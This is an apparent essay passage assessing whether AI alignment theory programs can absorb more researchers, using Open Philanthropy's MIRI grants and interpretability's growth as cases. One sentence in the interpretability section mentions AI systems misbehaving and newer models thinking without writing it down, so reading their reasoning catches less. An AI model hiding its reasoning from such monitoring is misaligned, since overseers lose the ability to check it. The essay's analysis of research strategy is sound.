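The most basic sign is a written problem whose solution an outsider would recognize. Wentworth and Lorell, for example, ask under what conditions one agent can guarantee that its latents are a function of another agent's. Someone who knows probability theory can check a proposed answer without asking them. A funder could test for this cheaply by giving two mathematicians the same problem and several attempted solutions, some of them wrong, and seeing whether they agree about which ones work. A founder can still fill a list with precise exercises that have no bearing on the program's main question, so it helps if the founder says beforehand what would change depending on the answer.

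A result obtained without the founder is better evidence, because it shows that other people can use the concepts. Gillen and Chiang's theorems are the best example so far. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* is a smaller one, in which a reader, as an exercise to understand Wentworth and Lorell's paper, gives a new proof of its first theorem using algebra with entropies instead of diagrams. Evidently people can now learn this material from the text, which Soares couldn't do with Wentworth's earlier posts, but proving a known theorem again is much easier than finding a new one. To interpret any such result, a funder would need to know who chose the problem, how much the founder helped, and how many other people tried and failed.

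Kwa's test is stricter than that, because a rival has to name the problem in advance and agree afterward that it has been solved. Otherwise a founder can search the literature for something the theory happens to solve. Appel and Kosoy's improved bound for repeated games comes fairly close to meeting this standard, although the people who set the earlier bound weren't competing to align AI. A success can also come from a founder's mathematical skill, with little help from the frame. And rivals who share a premise can solve each other's problems without making the premise any more likely. Still, the test would be easy to set up. The organizers of a conference on agent foundations at Carnegie Mellon in March 2026 planned for about 35 people, few enough for every founder there to write down one problem and what would count as solving it.

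Time to first contribution should be measured from when a newcomer starts to when they produce something another member relies on, and it should be counted for everyone who started. Wentworth left his job in late 2018 and got his first grant about a year later, and he guessed that someone with the same background who knew what they wanted could do it in a few months. But a grant isn't a contribution to anyone's program, and neither is a blog post that nobody uses. If a program reports that its members took three months but leaves out nine people who gave up, the figure only shows how quickly its best recruits contributed.

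The last thing to look for is problems that people can work on in parallel. Evidence of this would be several people making progress over the same months without waiting for one another. A list of twenty open problems isn't enough, because nineteen of them may depend on the answer to the first. Progress on open problems would also be stronger evidence than the parallel work of Kosoy's trainees, which has mostly been explaining existing ideas.

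### An error that outsiders found

A program also needs a way to find its mistakes before it adds people, or the recruits will build on them. The natural abstractions program provides a good recent example.

Around August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell posted a theorem about the looser kind of natural latent in Chiang's conjecture. According to the theorem, if someone replaces such a latent with a new one drawn at random using only the first observation, the new latent will satisfy the redundancy condition nearly as well as the old one. They meant to use the theorem in proving the conjecture.

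Gillen and Alfred Harwood worked through the proof as part of a Dovetail project and found that it dropped a term that doesn't always become small. They also had a counterexample in which the new latent's error was more than ten times the old one's. One of them was so sure this was a rounding error that he spent a full day looking for the bug. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar counterexamples and had also put them down to rounding. When they checked, they found a family of cases in which the ratio of the two errors grows without limit, and they wrote that they were more than 80% sure the flaw was fatal for a large part of their theory.

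About two weeks after the report, Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, credited the two finders and proved a replacement. It measures error differently. The original used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions P and Q by averaging ln(P/Q) over the outcomes that P expects. It therefore takes little notice of outcomes that P thinks rare and Q thinks common. If P gives an event a chance of one in a million and Q gives it one in ten, the divergence is about 0.11 measured from P and about 1.06 measured from Q. One reader guessed that this lopsidedness was what broke the original theorem. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average and is about 0.036 in either direction. With that measure, none of the new latent's errors exceeds five times the sum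 of the old latent's three:

largest new error ≤ 5 × (ε₁ + ε₂ + ε_med)

Here ε₁ and ε₂ are the two redundancy errors and ε_med is the mediation error.

This went much better than the earlier episode, when Soares knew about the trouble with finite cases for a year before publishing. The people who found the error belonged to another program and had a project that gave them time to read closely, and the founders answered within days. Error correction is hard to use as a test, though, because a program with no known errors may be careful or may have no readers, and one with many corrections may be careless. A funder can look at how long an error stayed up, who found it, and whether the founder told people which other results depended on it.

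### What a recruit costs at first

A program can pass several of these tests and still slow down when somebody joins. Count the founder's own output, working full time, as 1. If each of n recruits takes up a share s of the founder's time and produces an amount a, the program's output is

1 + n(a − s)

Suppose a new recruit takes up a fifth of the founder's time and produces a tenth of what the founder would produce working alone. With one recruit, the program produces 90% of the founder's solo output. With five, it produces 50%, and the founder does nothing but supervise. Over a ten-week fellowship, each fellow reduces the program's output by the equivalent of one week of the founder's work.

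The first year's loss is worth accepting if recruits improve and stay. Suppose that after a year the recruit needs only a twentieth of the founder's time and produces 0.4. The program's output is then 1.35, and it makes up the loss about three and a half months into the second year. But if the founder has to take on four people to keep one, and the other three leave after a year, making up the loss takes about fourteen months. A founder who expects AI to overtake the work within two years might reasonably decline to take on recruits.

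The formula also implies a maximum program size. One founder can supervise at most 1/s people, who together produce a/s. If recruits each produce 0.4 and always need a fifth of the founder's time, the limit is five recruits and an output of 2. If they need only a twentieth, the limit is twenty recruits and an output of 8, provided there are twenty independent problems to work on. Experienced members who can supervise newcomers remove the limit, which is one more reason to care whether anyone besides the founder understands the theory.

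All this assumes that the founder's work and a recruit's work are interchangeable. If only the founder can do the steps that must be done in sequence, and supervision takes a fifth of the founder's time, those steps will take at least 12.5 years instead of ten, no matter how much the recruit produces.

These figures don't measure how likely the program is to be right. Suppose program A has a 10% chance of being on the right track and, if it is, one more person would raise its chance of finishing in time from 20% to 30%. Program B has a 40% chance of being on the right track but, if it is, one more person would raise its chance of finishing in time only from 50% to 52%. The recruit adds 1 percentage point to the chance of success at A and 0.8 at B, so the recruit should join A, even though it is less likely to be right. Conversely, a program can keep many people usefully busy and still be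 wrong. Astronomers who believed that the Sun went around the Earth had well-posed problems to work on for more than a thousand years.

### How Open Philanthropy judged MIRI

In 2016, Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, considered a grant to MIRI of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. Its staff found MIRI's work especially hard to evaluate, so they set up an unusually thorough review.

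Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether one more researcher would contribute anything valuable, so it asked MIRI for a selection of recent results that favored newer staff. MIRI sent five that it thought particularly good. Four technical advisors, including Christiano and Chris Olah, shared the review of the four written papers with seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, a program officer, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. Everyone involved on Open Philanthropy's side then met for a day.

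Most reviewers found the work nontrivial but unimpressive. One paper impressed its outside reviewer, and an early draft by Kosoy got very mixed reviews. The advisors compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor, and thought a supervised student would have done much more. They also generally doubted that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for safety, especially if powerful AI came from deep learning within 20 years.

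Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 anyway. It was unsure of its own assessment, since few people were qualified to make one, and Christiano, the advisor who had thought about the subject longest, was the most optimistic. It also wanted more people and more varied approaches in the field. It expected to renew the grant the next year, but said that after two years it would probably need a stronger case that was easier to evaluate.

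One of the five results, logical induction, was so new that MIRI could present it only in person, so no outsider had reviewed it. Logical induction is a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. For example, someone who hasn't computed the trillionth digit of pi should give each possible digit a probability of about one in ten. Garrabrant and colleagues treated the probabilities as prices in a market where traders bet on theorems. They required that no trader using an efficiently computable strategy could make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. They then proved that an algorithm can set such prices, though far too slowly to be practical. An outsider can understand that requirement and check the proof.

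In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher whom others in that field regarded as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of that standing who was as excited about MIRI's work. It also worried less about seeming to endorse MIRI, because it had since made other grants in the area. Its advisors' views, on balance, still left it skeptical that the research was valuable, but it was now more confident that the research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable.

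One enthusiastic reviewer is fairly weak evidence for a decision of this size. If every qualified reader had a 10% chance of loving a mediocre paper, a funder who asked thirteen of them would have a 75% chance of finding at least one who did. Open Philanthropy reduced this risk partly by considering who the reviewer was, and it said it wouldn't usually make such a grant on this basis alone. However, MIRI (2016) pointed out that work criticized in the negative reviews led directly to logical induction. Reviewers can judge how hard an intermediate step was, but they can't easily judge where it will lead.

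The reviewer's praise also settled only one of the review's two questions, whether the mathematics was good. MIRI and its critics still disagreed about whether it was relevant, for reasons that had little to do with any paper. *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case* traces part of the disagreement to MIRI's pessimism about aligning advanced AI without theory more principled than current machine learning. A funder who doesn't share that pessimism can think the theorem is good and still choose to fund other work.

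Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) records a further grant of $2,652,500 over two years, made in February 2019. By then a committee was recommending the grants, and Open Philanthropy described the pros and cons as much the same as before. It had more than doubled its support in 2017 and kept it high without ever becoming convinced of the research. MIRI ended the team in 2024 because it thought time was too short, which is close to what the advisors had worried about in 2016. Logical induction had passed a demanding test of quality, but that test couldn't show how much time was left.

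### When a program does attract people

Mechanistic interpretability has attracted plenty of recruits. It began with a small group around Olah, and the 2020 paper that introduced its method of studying "circuits" of connected neurons had six authors. In April 2024, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* still described the field as small but growing quite quickly. Less than a year later, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) had authors from at least a dozen companies, nonprofits and universities. Arb Research estimates that 30 to 60 FTEs work on the pragmatic branch alone, which is described below. That is roughly as many people as in all six theory programs combined.

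People could join without Olah's permission or explanation. A newcomer can download a trained network, look for a pattern in it and show the result to others, who can look at the same network.

A 2021 paper, quoted at length in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), described the ambitious original aim of interpretability research as reverse-engineering a network's computations, much as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into readable code. The big laboratories have since moved away from this aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy et al., 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team would work on specific safety problems and measure progress with experimental tasks. Anthropic's team has made a similar change. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team had mainly tried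 to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but now favors work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

The team changed direction partly because the full account turned out to be very difficult. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* tells how a breakthrough in 2023 brought tens of millions of dollars into the field. Methods that had worked on artificially simple models then failed on real ones, and different teams mapping the same AI got different maps. But Lindsey also gives reasons that would apply even if the old research had gone well. AI systems have misbehaved in ways that need investigating, and newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning catches less. So the team also changed direction because its skills had become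 useful sooner than it expected.

A worse problem may be that much of the field grew out of a mistaken belief. Many researchers came to believe that a network with too few neurons folds unrelated concepts together, so that a single neuron might respond to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If so, nobody could study the neurons directly, so much of the field began training second networks, such as sparse autoencoders, to untangle the first. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that this was largely a misreading. Cammarata and Olah had found the standard example in 2019, a circuit in which a car concept seemed to hide among neurons for dogs. The two of them showed no other such circuit, and Cammarata has never seen another and knows of no other that has been published. In preliminary checks of a modern language model, about 90% of neurons had one main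 job.

Other interpretability researchers were less enthusiastic than the headlines. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, calls it an important advance but warns against comparing the 90% with the 1.7% that an older project found, because the two figures measure different things. If Cammarata is even partly right, though, hundreds of capable people shared the founders' mistake and spent several years working around an obstacle that two of the founders had shown in only one circuit. Adding people to a program early multiplies the founder's mistakes unless some of the recruits are assigned to check the foundations.

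### When AI can prove the theorems

A theory program used to need recruits both to prove things and to decide what to prove. Proving things has become cheap. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI set an unreleased version of its Astra model to work on ten problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. The model solved all ten, for less than $2,000 each. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (Mowshowitz) lists the results, which include the first proof that non-sofic groups exist, a central question in group theory, and the refutation of Alain Connes's long-standing conjecture. OpenAI also published formalizations in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

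Willison notes that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If only one attempt in ten succeeds, each solution costs $20,000, and the $400,000 that Kosoy's group spent in a year would pay for twenty. At that price, it is hard to justify hiring a mathematician to prove theorems that someone has already stated exactly.

Agent foundations doesn't seem to have produced anything like the ten proofs yet, and the recorded uses of AI are modest. In ARC's 2026 contest, language models did almost all the work on one entry. The year before, a language model helped Wentworth and Lorell prove one of the intermediate results while they were repairing their theorem. After Lorell posted the replacement, a reader who hadn't tried to understand it in depth had Claude write a program to search for counterexamples, and the program found none.

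The same episode left open which measure of error is right for natural latents. The new proof holds for one measure, the old theorem was false for another, and Lorell says they aren't sure which is right. Proving more theorems about both won't settle the question, because someone has to decide what the measure is for. Wentworth has long held that most of the value and difficulty in this research lie in finding the right exact version of a vague idea. One skeptic of rapid AI progress similarly argued that, in mathematics generally, coming up with a concept mathematicians find interesting is a much narrower achievement than proving something new.

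AI may learn to do that too. It already makes definitions quicker to test, because a founder can propose one in the morning and have a model try to prove or refute its consequences by evening. The speedup depends on how much of the founder's time went to proofs. If proofs took 30% of it and now take none, the program runs about 1.4 times as fast, or 3.3 times as fast if they took 70%. Either way, the remaining work needs someone who understands what the theory is supposed to capture, and such people take the longest to train.

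Funders will have to interpret some of the tests differently. A new theorem from an outsider used to show that the outsider had learned the program's concepts, but now it may show only that they pasted the definitions into an AI model. A better test is whether the outsider chose the problem and can explain why the answer matters. Exact problem statements are more useful than before, since a program that has them can get help from a model without recruiting anybody. The founder still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended problem, which a proof checker can't do.

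### Two programs compared

Natural abstractions and the learning-theoretic agenda have the fullest public records. The grades below are judgments about whether each program could make use of more people now. A program could do well on every row even if its theory of agents is wrong.

| Test | Natural abstractions | Learning-theoretic agenda |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider could recognize a solution | Good for the translation question. The right measure of error is unsettled | Good. One example is whether a fast algorithm can match the 2025 regret bound |
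| Someone got a result without the founder | Good. Gillen and Chiang proved new theorems, and a reader proved an old one again | Partial. Trainees mostly explained known results, and Appel is a close collaborator |
| The program solved a rival's problem | Weak. The link to condensation joined two similar theories | Partial. It improved a bound from research on learning among several agents, though not one set by a rival in alignment |
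| Outsiders found errors and the founder accepted them | Good since 2025, poor before | Little evidence. Few people know the theory well enough to find any |
| Newcomers contribute soon | Partial. Gillen and Chiang needed one short residency, but both knew the field already | Weak. Applicants must already have proved original theorems |
| People can work in parallel | Unclear. The next main step has no exact statement yet | Plausible but untested. Kosoy lists separate projects, and no large group has tried them |
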